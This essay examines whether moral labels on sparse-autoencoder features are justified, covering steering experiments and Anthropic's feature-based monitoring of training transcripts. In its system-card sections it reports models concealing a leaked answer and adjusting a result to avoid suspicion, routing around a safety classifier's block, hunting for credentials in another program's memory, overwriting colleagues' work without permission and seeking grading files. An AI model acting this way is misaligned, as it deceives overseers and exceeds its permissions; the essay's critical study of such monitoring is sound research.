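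A suitable strength depends on the model. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average vector length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore less than 1 percent of the usual length in Qwen but 29 percent in Llama. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the vector's usual length:

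ρ = c / average length of x

They kept ρ between −0.20 and 0.20 in their main tests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of 500 and 1,000 on Qwen, which are about 0.32 and 0.63 by the same measure, although the two groups averaged the length over different kinds of text.

The prompts matter as much as the steering strength. Some should give the model a chance to show the named behaviour, and others should be unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe. A feature that changes every answer in the same way should not get a narrow moral name.

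### The 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues labelled features in Claude 3 Sonnet from passages that activate them. They then clamped the features during conversations and coding tasks, on prompts where the features were otherwise inactive. The experiment therefore did not guarantee that a feature's steering effect would match its label, and the group considers the matches compelling evidence for the labels.

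*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports experiments on a feature for errors in computer code. When researchers raised the feature on a correct program, Claude made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. If the feature merely added words about bugs, that could explain the first result but not the second. In one variation, Claude rewrote the code without the error, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

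The moral examples are less conclusive. With the "sycophantic praise" feature set to five times its maximum, Claude gave a user over-the-top praise. This supports the word "praise" in the label, and shows that a feature whose printed passages come from stories and dialogue can affect what the model tells its user. It doesn't settle whether "sycophantic" is right. A better test would be to have a user confidently state a wrong date and check whether the steered model corrects it.

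Five times the maximum is also far outside the feature's normal range. At ten times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude identify itself as the bridge, which was false. Likewise, if steering a "guilt" feature made a model say it felt guilty, the statement would be evidence of the feature's effect on the model's words, not of how the model feels.

Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, but it answered truthfully when the group increased the activation of either the "internal conflicts and dilemmas" feature or the "openness and honesty" feature. If they had tried only the honesty feature, the result would have looked like clear support for its name.

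A truthful answer is weaker support for the name "honesty" the more often features with other names have the same effect. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that a feature represents honesty, and that 90 percent of honesty features would produce a truthful answer here. A truthful answer raises that chance to 67 percent if 5 percent of other features would also produce one, but only to 14 percent if 60 percent would. These figures are invented, but the second successful feature is a reason to think that the real percentage is not negligible.

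The shared effect has at least two possible explanations. The two features might promote honesty in different ways. For example, a model focused on a conflict might be more likely to mention that it cannot do what the user asked. Or the false claim might be so easily disrupted that almost any strong steering would replace it, and the replacement happens to be the truth. Steering with unrelated features and random directions would test the second explanation.

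Other prompts could test whether the two names distinguish the features. Steering with a feature for inner conflict should make the model hesitate when choosing between two restaurants, where honesty is not at issue. Steering with an honesty feature should make it admit a plain arithmetic mistake, which involves no dilemma. If each feature produced both effects, neither label would be specific enough.

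### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually check a label using only a single feature at a single strength. They propose a grid that varies the strength and compares the feature with groups of features and with random directions. Their main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, which tends to answer questions such as "what fascinates you?" with talk of consciousness, existence and reality. They looked for features that were more active on such answers than on recipes or repair instructions.

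One feature the researchers found, number 26221, fired on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". A reader could easily turn this label into a moral one, since a model that denies having feelings may seem modest or candid. The researchers steered the feature on eight questions about the model's nature, including "Are you sentient?", and generated 12 answers to each question at each steering strength.

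| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words relative to unsteered answers | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

The third column compares the share of distinct words in a steered answer (distinct words divided by total words) with the share in unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its share of distinct words is at least 0.60.

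Raising the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply caused them. At +500, many answers instead took on a contemplative voice, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that one direction produces both disclaimers and contemplation, and that the original label described only the disclaimers.

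The table supports a weaker conclusion. At +1,000, the model was repeating itself and no answer was intact, so we can learn little about the feature from the absence of disclaimers. Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact. The researchers acknowledge that the contemplative voice was fully coherent in only a minority of cases. At −500, where the text remained mostly intact, disclaimers became somewhat less common, which is consistent with the label.

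The original label may also have been poor from the start. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, given the feature's four strongest unsteered examples, described them as introspective reflection and did not mention disclaimers. From that description, one would roughly expect a contemplative voice at +500. Two copies that saw the steered answers independently added that the contemplation applied "indiscriminately to any topic". This is useful information about the feature's effect, but the steered answers included recipes and car repairs, while the unsteered examples came only from introspective questions.

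Feature 3997 in Gemma-2-2B, whose label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans, gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent of answers, and answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent. The text was almost as varied as before, and 88.9 percent of it was intact. At least 61 percent of the answers therefore contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say that the voice replaced the disclaimer. The feature does seem to affect disclaimers, as its label suggests, but it also affects the use of "we", which the label doesn't mention.

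To find out how common such changes are, the researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule picked out one feature, which turned out to produce words separated by commas, and missed the disclaimer feature. The researchers therefore give no estimate of how many labels are incomplete.

### Telling a changed answer from a broken one

The screening failed partly because standard checks for broken text are weak. This study's check flags very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of the same character. It flagged none of the answers produced by steering the disclaimer feature at +500 and only 2.1 percent at +1,000, although almost all were highly repetitive.

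Another common check measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. It can score repetitive text above text with a real change of style, because repetition is easier to predict. Researchers who rely on either check alone may mistake a breakdown in the model's output for a change in behaviour.

Two other Qwen features show the difference. Raising a feature labelled for humans creating art increased the share of answers with philosophical words from 50 to 98.6 percent at +500, with a small decline at +1,000. For a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share dropped from 48.6 to 1.4 percent at +1,000, but 88.9 percent of those answers were word loops or nonsense, so the drop is weak evidence that the feature suppresses philosophy. Steering a "deception" feature could similarly seem to stop a model from lying when the model can no longer form a sentence.

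### Three features together and random directions

Steering one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are steered together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. Suppressing any of them alone at −500 left recipes and repair instructions readable. When they suppressed all three together, some answers, including one headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with invented codes.

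The sum of the three directions is 1.91 times as long as one of them, so a joint coefficient of −500 gives a push of about 955. A fair comparison is therefore with other pushes of about 1,000, not with a single feature at −500.

| What the researchers suppressed or added | Answers with placeholder codes | Explanation the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 | – |
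| The philosophy-of-mind feature alone, at −1,000 | 1 of 90 | This feature alone is responsible |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 | Any three features active on ordinary tasks would do |

The last two rows give strong evidence against the explanations being tested. The rate was 9.7 percent for the original group and 0.25 percent for the random directions, and three of the six random cases were false positives caused by ordinary brackets, as in "fiscal year (FY)". The comparison with the single feature is less decisive because the two 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. The whole result also depends on seven answers, and four of those are recipes for tomato soup.

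These figures count only one kind of damage. Random directions produced very short or looping text in 8.5 percent of answers, compared with 4.2 percent for the original group and 8.3 to 54.2 percent for the other sets of three features. A random direction can therefore damage answers too. It shows what a push of that size does by itself, so steering supports a feature's label only if its effect differs from this.

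Results in the other two models were similar. In Gemma, raising three features together broke 21 of 36 answers to practical questions, while equally strong pushes in random directions broke 2 of 120. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8 percent of such answers, and an equally strong push against one of them broke 12.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Random directions broke none of 120. The direction of the push mattered in all three models, but in Llama the extra damage from suppressing three features rather than one may come only from the larger push.

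The labels "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder" don't suggest that a model needs those features to write a recipe. Suppose someone suppressed "honesty", "guilt" and "empathy" together and the model began giving false answers. The model might simply have lost the ability to fill in an answer sensibly, even if it seemed to have lost its conscience. A good way to check would be to ask it for a soup recipe with the same features suppressed.

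### What activates a feature and what it changes

A sparse autoencoder feature's label and its effect can differ. The encoder weights eᵢ determine which passages a labeller sees, but steering uses the direction dᵢ, which is a separate list of numbers. Training connects the two, because a feature should fire when its direction helps to rebuild the vector, but it doesn't make them equal. The model's later layers also determine how steering along dᵢ changes the text.

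Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite several studies that found this gap in practice. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations of single neurons by intervening on them. Even explanations with high confidence scores predicted causal effects poorly. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues found that steering beyond a certain range of strengths reduced the model's abilities. They also found side effects and a mismatch between the contexts that activated features and the behaviour that steering produced.

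One remedy is to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* and showed that descriptions based on activating text failed to capture causal effects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored features separately for input and output and found that they seldom scored highly on both. A feature with the most convincing top-activating examples may therefore be of little use for steering.

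A moral feature is safer to describe twice, once by the text that activates it and once by its effect on the output. A hypothetical feature might have the input description "witnesses who tell the truth in court" and the output description "makes phrases such as 'I must admit' more likely". Neither description supports calling the feature "honesty", because a model can write "I must admit" before a lie. A feature with a non-moral label can also produce moral-sounding text. In the Secret Agenda experiments, a feature labelled for articles and linking words produced guilty-sounding admissions.

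An output description is supported only for the steering conditions tested. Steering Ronge and colleagues' tennis feature, for example, produced outputs about soccer at one strength and tennis at another, so the description should give the strength, the layer and the prompts.

### Steering toward moral foundations

Yu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far that features selected for moral content can shift a model's moral answers. They studied 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half before chat training and half after. Like Reblitz-Richardson, they used Moral Foundations Theory, but they left out liberty and used the other five foundations.

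They began with about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation. A scene for care might describe a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines in a play. For comparison, they wrote a similar number of scenes in the same format that break a social convention without breaking a moral rule. They then calculated a direction for each foundation:

v = average vector for the foundation's scenes − average vector for the social-norm scenes

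Subtracting the social-norm scenes removes much of what comes from the format or from odd behaviour in general, but not what comes from subjects that are more common in moral scenes, such as injury or government.

The researchers had sparse autoencoders for only four of the models. For each model, they chose the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with v. They did not use labels, so an appealing moral word could not influence the selection. They added the ten directions, scaled the sum to length 1 and steered with it.

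The test was a questionnaire in which the model rates moral statements from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues did not have the model write an answer. They read the probability of each rating and calculated the expected score:

S = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

A model that gives equal probability to 4 and 5 scores 4.5. This method can detect shifts too small to change the rating the model would give.

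With the full directions v, the score for the matching foundation rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope was 0.41 before chat training and 1.42 after it. At the strongest main setting, ρ = 0.20, those slopes correspond to changes of 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale. For Mistral-7B, the slopes were 0.13 before chat training and 2.62 after it, which correspond to changes of about 0.03 and 0.52 points at the same setting.

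The groups of ten features had a larger effect than the full direction in 17 of the 20 combinations tested, but they sometimes also reduced the model's accuracy more. On a test of general knowledge, the chat-trained Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 3.45 percentage points when steered with the features, compared with 0.60 for the full direction. This loss is far smaller than the collapse that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw in Qwen, so broken text is unlikely to explain the main results.

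The result of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers chose the layer. For each foundation, they tested every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise, provided that the response was close to a straight line. Small changes to a network's vectors often produce nearly straight-line responses. A random direction that raised the score at some layers and lowered it at others could also pass, since Llama-3.1-8B alone has 32 layers to choose from. Yu and colleagues report no steering with random directions, so we don't know how many would pass by chance.

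It is also unclear how specific the effects are, because the main results give the score only for the foundation being steered. If a direction made the model rate every statement more highly, it would seem to increase whichever foundation the researchers measured. Loyalty and authority are a particular concern because all 14 models represented posts about the two very similarly. Steering toward loyalty could plausibly raise the authority score nearly as much as the loyalty score.

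A second experiment partly answers this objection. Yu and colleagues steered along the direction from authority to care and gave the models a different questionnaire, on personal values, with scores adjusted for a general tendency to give high ratings. The six value scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 percent). This is good evidence that some of the directions affect answers on more than one questionnaire. But the six scores overlap, since one is the average of two others, and the results varied widely between models. With a question on political views counted as a seventh measure, four models matched all seven predictions and one matched none. The experiment also used full directions, not sparse autoencoder features.

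### Do the steering effects support the labels?

GPT-5.1 labelled the features afterwards, from the passages in 50,000 web documents that activated them most strongly. It was told to describe the pattern neutrally first and to assign a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong. Five reviewers who knew the theory then checked the labels and corrected about 8 percent of them. Some of the moral labels still seem stronger than the evidence supports.

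| Foundation assigned | Model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity |
| Care | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low-calorie, nutrient-dense healthy food descriptions |
| Fairness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Evidence strength, grading, and quality of studies |
| Authority | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles |
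| Sanctity | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Health, immunity, and purity-from-disease discourse |

The moral names in the left-hand column are much stronger claims than the labels in the right-hand column, which are fairly cautious claims about wording. A feature for descriptions of atrocities may well be relevant to care, but one for healthy food is linked to care only by a long chain of associations, and one for assistant professors has little to do with respecting authority.

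The steering results can't show whether these names are right, because the researchers always steered ten features together. The food feature might have helped raise the care scores, lowered them, or had no effect. Removing one feature from the group at a time would show which ones matter. GPT-5.1 identified no loyalty features with high confidence, although steering toward loyalty still changed the loyalty scores. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample of documents, but it could also be another case in which a feature's effect doesn't match the text that activates it.

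The best support for a concept claim comes from Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that the researchers had not used to calculate the directions. In models without chat training, every direction separated moral posts from social-norm posts better than chance, even though the posts were worded quite differently from the one-sentence scenes. The separation was modest, with a moral post scoring higher than a social-norm post about 66 percent of the time on average in the best of these models. Because this result is for the full directions, it supports a concept claim about "care" as a direction in the model more than about any single feature.

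On behaviour, the study supports only the claim that groups of features can change how a model rates moral statements. Yu and colleagues call this moral behaviour, but a higher rating for compassion does not show that the model would treat a distressed user more kindly. They acknowledge that they did not measure effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxic language. Researchers could test whether steering makes the model act with more care by having it respond to a user in difficulty and asking people to judge the help it offers, without telling them which answers came from steering.

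The study does not test the motive claim. A model can learn from text by and about caring people how such a person would fill in a questionnaire, and steering could make it rely more on that information. Its care score would then rise whether or not concern for anyone influenced its other answers.

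## Judging a published case, the "guilt and shame" feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses labelled features to look for misconduct while it trains its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released in April to selected partners only, describes the method and some of the episodes it found. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model was planning to empty some files. The published evidence doesn't establish that the model felt guilty, or even that it knew it was doing wrong, though a reader could easily conclude either.

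### How Anthropic chose features and flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers listed in advance the concepts they wanted to monitor, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). An automated system built contrasting pairs of prompts, which the researchers used to find a feature for each concept. Anthropic doesn't publish its pairs, but one for deception might be "The clerk hid the loss from the auditor" and "The clerk told the auditor about the loss". The researchers also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

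Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant. For each feature, it took the highest activation anywhere in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a reference collection, the calibration set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. After further filtering for concerning behaviour, people read the worst cases. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems this uncovered but never used the activations themselves to reward or penalise the model.

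The filter is a sensible way to handle portrayed conduct, but it also hides evidence about how well the labels fit. If 95 percent of the transcripts flagged for guilt were novels and court reports, that would matter when naming the feature, but Anthropic doesn't report how many it removed. The remaining transcripts have already been checked for whether they suit the concept, so even a poor label could look convincing in the published examples.

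### The emptied files and the search for grading criteria

In the guilt episode, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. The guilt feature fired while the model was considering this. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the feature's number as 96697, which readers can substitute for the name to try McDermott's test.

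Anthropic accepts that emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, but worries that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". This wording rests on two assumptions beyond the activation itself: that the feature represents moral wrongdoing, and that the wrongdoing it represents is the emptying of the files.

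Either assumption could be false. The feature might respond to any awkward workaround, to reasoning that sounds apologetic, or to destroying data, which in programming is often a mistake but rarely immoral. Anthropic treats the missing tool as an implied restriction, but a programmer asked to remove some files might well empty them without feeling guilty if the delete command were broken.

"Guilt and shame" would also be an odd name for a motive here, since guilt usually gives a person a reason to stop or make amends, and the model went ahead. At most, the feature could show how the model represented the action, while something else led it to act. The simplest candidate explanation is that the model had a task to finish and no deletion tool.

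In another episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" (2527250 in the same unofficial summary) fired as the model searched the file system for anything related to scoring its task. The model eventually found files containing the grading criteria. The search is a good reason for a person to read the transcript, whatever the feature is called. The model might have been looking for a way to cheat, or for a clearer statement of what the task required. The label suggests the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

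### What the model's text and other readings add

For several other episodes, Anthropic compares the features with the model's written reasoning and with the output of an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe an internal vector in ordinary language. The verbalizer can invent details, but the researchers consider consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, solid evidence that the concept is present. The verbalizer and the features both draw on the same model's activity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources.

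In the clearest case of concealment, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened the confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features labeled as strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired as it did so. The model's written reasoning is already good evidence that it intended to conceal the leak, and the feature labels add little to it.

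Anthropic also notes that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the original search, and takes this as a sign that the leak was accidental. That is plausible, since the search had another purpose. However, the features' inactivity is evidence of an accident only if they usually activate during deliberate cheating, and in the Secret Agenda experiments the features labelled for deception were mostly inactive while the model lied.

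In another episode, a safety classifier (a separate program that blocks risky actions) stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to have the user add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the model's text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

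The same distinction would have been useful in the guilt episode. The feature could track a departure from the expected method without the model judging that departure immoral. Anthropic reports no verbalizer output for that episode and no text from it in which the model expresses guilt.

### Steering with emotions

To find out what influences destructive behaviour, Anthropic collected real transcripts from its coding tool in which an earlier version of the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

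The researchers tried sparse autoencoder features whose labels looked relevant, along with two other kinds of direction, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from contrasting the model's activity on stories about characters who feel different emotions, and persona vectors come from contrasting its activity when prompts give it different personalities.

| Direction that the researchers increased | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
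|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic calls the emotional effects somewhat unexpected, and they are a problem for anyone who reads such labels as motives. Someone who saw "peaceful" active in a transcript would probably predict restraint. The researchers suggest that positive emotion pushes the model to act, while negative emotion makes it stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad.

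The evidence for these effects is better than the evidence about guilt. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think, while the negative and careful vectors were less active. This pattern matches the steering results. The published charts also compare steering up with steering down, which helps to cancel out damage that any strong steering might cause. But none of the three groups with reliable effects consists of sparse autoencoder features, even though the researchers had chosen some of those features because they seemed relevant.

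### A feature that stopped the action in both directions

The most informative steering result for moral labels concerns a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". It had fired while the model was looking for login credentials that it needed but had not received. The model searched files and running processes, and finally tried to read the credentials from another program's memory.

Anthropic found that raising the feature strongly suppressed the hunt, often because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. If the feature were a drive to do risky things, raising it should have made the hunt more persistent. Lowering the feature also reduced the hunt, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one led to refusals.

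Comparing only upward with downward steering can also hide an effect. Suppose the model searches for credentials in 60 percent of unsteered runs, and in 10 percent when researchers steer the feature in either direction. The difference between up and down is zero, although steering either way has a large effect. Such a feature could look irrelevant in the charts for destructive actions.

Anthropic proposes that the effect of such features depends on their strength. At low strength, the feature brings a forbidden action to mind and makes it more likely. At high strength, its negative associations activate what the researchers call a "guilt/refusal circuit", which overrides the action. As evidence, they report that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense.

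The feature is only slightly similar to its three closest emotions, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Each has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for about 1.7 percent of the squared length of the feature's direction (0.13² ≈ 0.017). A similarity of this size can still exceed chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it supports the idea of a negative tone, but none of the three emotions is guilt. The observed behavior was refusal, and the word "guilt" comes from the name of the proposed circuit.

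The text was coherent and the hunt stopped in different ways, which is evidence against a general disruption of the model. But Anthropic reports no comparison with random directions for this experiment.

If the dual role is real, an active feature may make an act more likely, make it less likely, or represent it without affecting it. The guilt feature might have come closer than anything else in the model's activity to stopping it from emptying the files. Anthropic doesn't report steering that feature, and the results could also depend on the stage of post-training at which someone steered it, because the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

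### How many flags are false alarms

A threshold at the 99th percentile sounds strict, but it flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts for each feature. If misconduct is much rarer than that, most flags will be false. Let p be the share of transcripts with real misconduct, s the share of those that the feature flags, and f the share of ordinary transcripts that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

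sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the feature is very good and flags 90 percent of misconduct, so s = 0.90 and f = 0.01. In a million transcripts, the results would be:

| Transcripts with misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Detecting more of the true cases can't fix this by itself. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, if a feature flagged every true case and about 1 percent of the other transcripts, about 91 percent of the flagged transcripts would still be false positives.

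Real rates of misconduct are uncertain, but some are very low. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. That figure is for a different model, includes only the cases that monitoring caught, and counts single completions in internal use rather than whole training transcripts. It still suggests that the bottom row of the table is plausible.

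Monitoring more concepts produces more false alarms. If 20 features each had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding their thresholds on an ordinary transcript, about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Long transcripts also add false alarms, because the method uses the maximum activation and a longer transcript gives each feature more chances to exceed its threshold. If every 1,000-token stretch had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, a 10,000-token transcript would have a 9.6 percent chance.

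### Flags as a guide to reading

A defender of the method can accept all these numbers, because a flag only has to show people where to look. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, someone would need to read about 1,000 random transcripts to find one case of misconduct, but only about 12 of the flagged transcripts in the example. Automatic filtering would reduce the work further, as long as it didn't discard too many real cases.

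This is a strong defence. The guilt flag led people to a training environment with a missing tool, which was worth finding whether or not the feature has anything to do with guilt. A flag that said "Feature 96697 is unusually active" would have led them to the same transcript. Anthropic presents the episodes partly as evidence that such monitoring is useful. The episodes support that claim, although a count of the problems found in an equal number of randomly chosen transcripts would support it better.

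The defence does not cover every later use of a label. Reading the transcript can confirm that the model emptied the files, but not that it felt or represented guilt if the only sign of guilt is the activation that caused the flag. If a summary presents the label as a finding about the model, that finding needs the same evidence as any other claim.

Summaries also reach people who never see the passages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features "related to concealment, strategic manipulation" and avoiding suspicion during transgressive actions. The phrase "features related to" is careful, but a policymaker could easily remember only that the model was manipulative.

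### The guilt label against the earlier tests

The table applies the tests from the preceding sections to the guilt feature. "Unreported" means the system card gives no result, so the feature might still pass that test.

| Test | Result | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can inspect passages behind the label | Met | A figure shows top-activating examples and the feature's strongest effects on the next token |
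| The label predicts activations on new text, including weak ones, better than a random baseline | Unreported | No label score |
| The feature responds to guilt in unfamiliar wording, and not to guilt vocabulary alone | Unreported | No test that separates the two |
| The label still fits after a check of neighbouring features, other dictionary sizes and other seeds | Unreported | Results from one sparse autoencoder |
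| The feature fires during the model's own conduct | Met | One episode |
| It stays silent when the same conduct is plainly allowed | Unreported | No matched transcript |
| The episode is a clear case of wrongdoing | Unmet | The missing tool was a bug, and the solution was valid |
| Steering the feature changes the conduct | Unreported | Steering results only for other features and vectors |
| The named motive explains the action better than an ordinary one | Unmet | The model had files to remove and no tool for deleting them |

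The matched transcript would be easy to produce. Researchers could give the model the same task, with the same tool missing, and add a sentence from the user saying that emptying the files is fine. If the feature fired just as strongly, it would probably be tracking the workaround or the loss of data. If it did not fire, there would be much stronger evidence that the feature represents wrongdoing, though not that the model feels guilt.

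### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, kept the contrasting prompts and the 99th-percentile threshold. It added a reverse search, in which a Claude model starts from a transcript known to be concerning and examines the active features for signs that contradict the stated reasoning. The most notable pattern was what Anthropic calls "knowing dishonesty", though it cautions that the dishonesty was not necessarily strategic.

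In one example, the model described an image that was not there while a "missing attachment" feature fired. The label plainly identifies the fact that the answer left out. It is good evidence that the model had this information, but not that the model used it and chose to mislead. In the other example, a "not legitimate" feature fired as the model gave up a correct claim under pressure from a user. That label is harder to interpret because it could refer to the model's new answer or the user's objection.

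The May card also has a control that the earlier experiments on destructive actions lacked. When the researchers suppressed directions for awareness of being evaluated, misconduct increased. When they steered with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, misconduct also increased, but by less. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from steering itself.

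By June, the method had changed further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, describes trained probes that ran on every transcript for most of post-training. The researchers followed up mainly with an improved form of verbalizer. They also tried to use sparse autoencoders to measure the model's awareness of being graded, but failed, either because the dictionary had no suitable features or because their way of interpreting features was inadequate.

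The wording became more careful in one important place, where Anthropic warns that a verbalizer's output, on its own, indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept but does not establish that it is "reasoning about or acting on" that concept. The same caution would also suit the guilt feature. Stronger language remains elsewhere. The June card's summary describes the model as aware that its reckless actions are transgressive, and one episode is headed "Knowingly bypassing a no-internet rule".

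Probes have the naming problem too, since researchers choose the concept before they train the probe. One of the June probes, for "feeling bored", unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution without telling the user. The flag was useful, but it doesn't show that the model cheated out of boredom.

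## Deciding which name the evidence justifies

Psychologists faced a similar problem in naming what personality tests measure. A psychologist may want to call a test score "anxiety" or "rigidity", but nobody can observe the trait directly to check. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to defend such a name. They call the trait a construct, which is an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect test results to reflect. Construct validation means showing that a test measures the construct. It is needed when no outside measure, or criterion, is good enough to define the trait by itself.

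A feature labelled "honesty" can be checked against readers' ratings, lists of words related to honesty, and records of what a model did. Each captures part of honesty, but none defines it.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that X may measure academic ambition instead.

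Further results could decide between anxiety and ambition. Suppose X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). Anxiety would explain all of these. Suppose also that X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. Ambition should be related to at least some of those, so it becomes a poor explanation. The pattern of relations expected of a trait is called its nomological network, which Trochim translates as "lawful network" in *The Nomological Network*.

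In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave two kinds of evidence their usual names. Convergent evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence shows that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits. A list of top-activating examples is at best convergent evidence for a label.

For "honesty", the obvious rivals are politeness, confession and accuracy, which often occur in the same passages. These invented examples separate them:

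| Rival name | Honesty without it | The rival without honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Your singing is dreadful," said the teacher, when the pupil asked for her real opinion. | "I loved every note," said the guest, who had slept through the concert. |
| Confession | The surveyor told the buyer that the roof would soon need replacing. | "I broke the window," said Tom, to protect the sister who had broken it. |
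| Accuracy | The witness gave the date she remembered, which was wrong by a day. | The clerk said the last train had gone, hoping to strand the traveller. He didn't know that it really had. |

An honesty feature should fire on the middle column but not on the right-hand one. If it fires on Tom but not on the surveyor, "admissions" is a better name. The accuracy row is the hardest, because honesty there depends on what the speaker believes, and judging by the facts would give the opposite answer.

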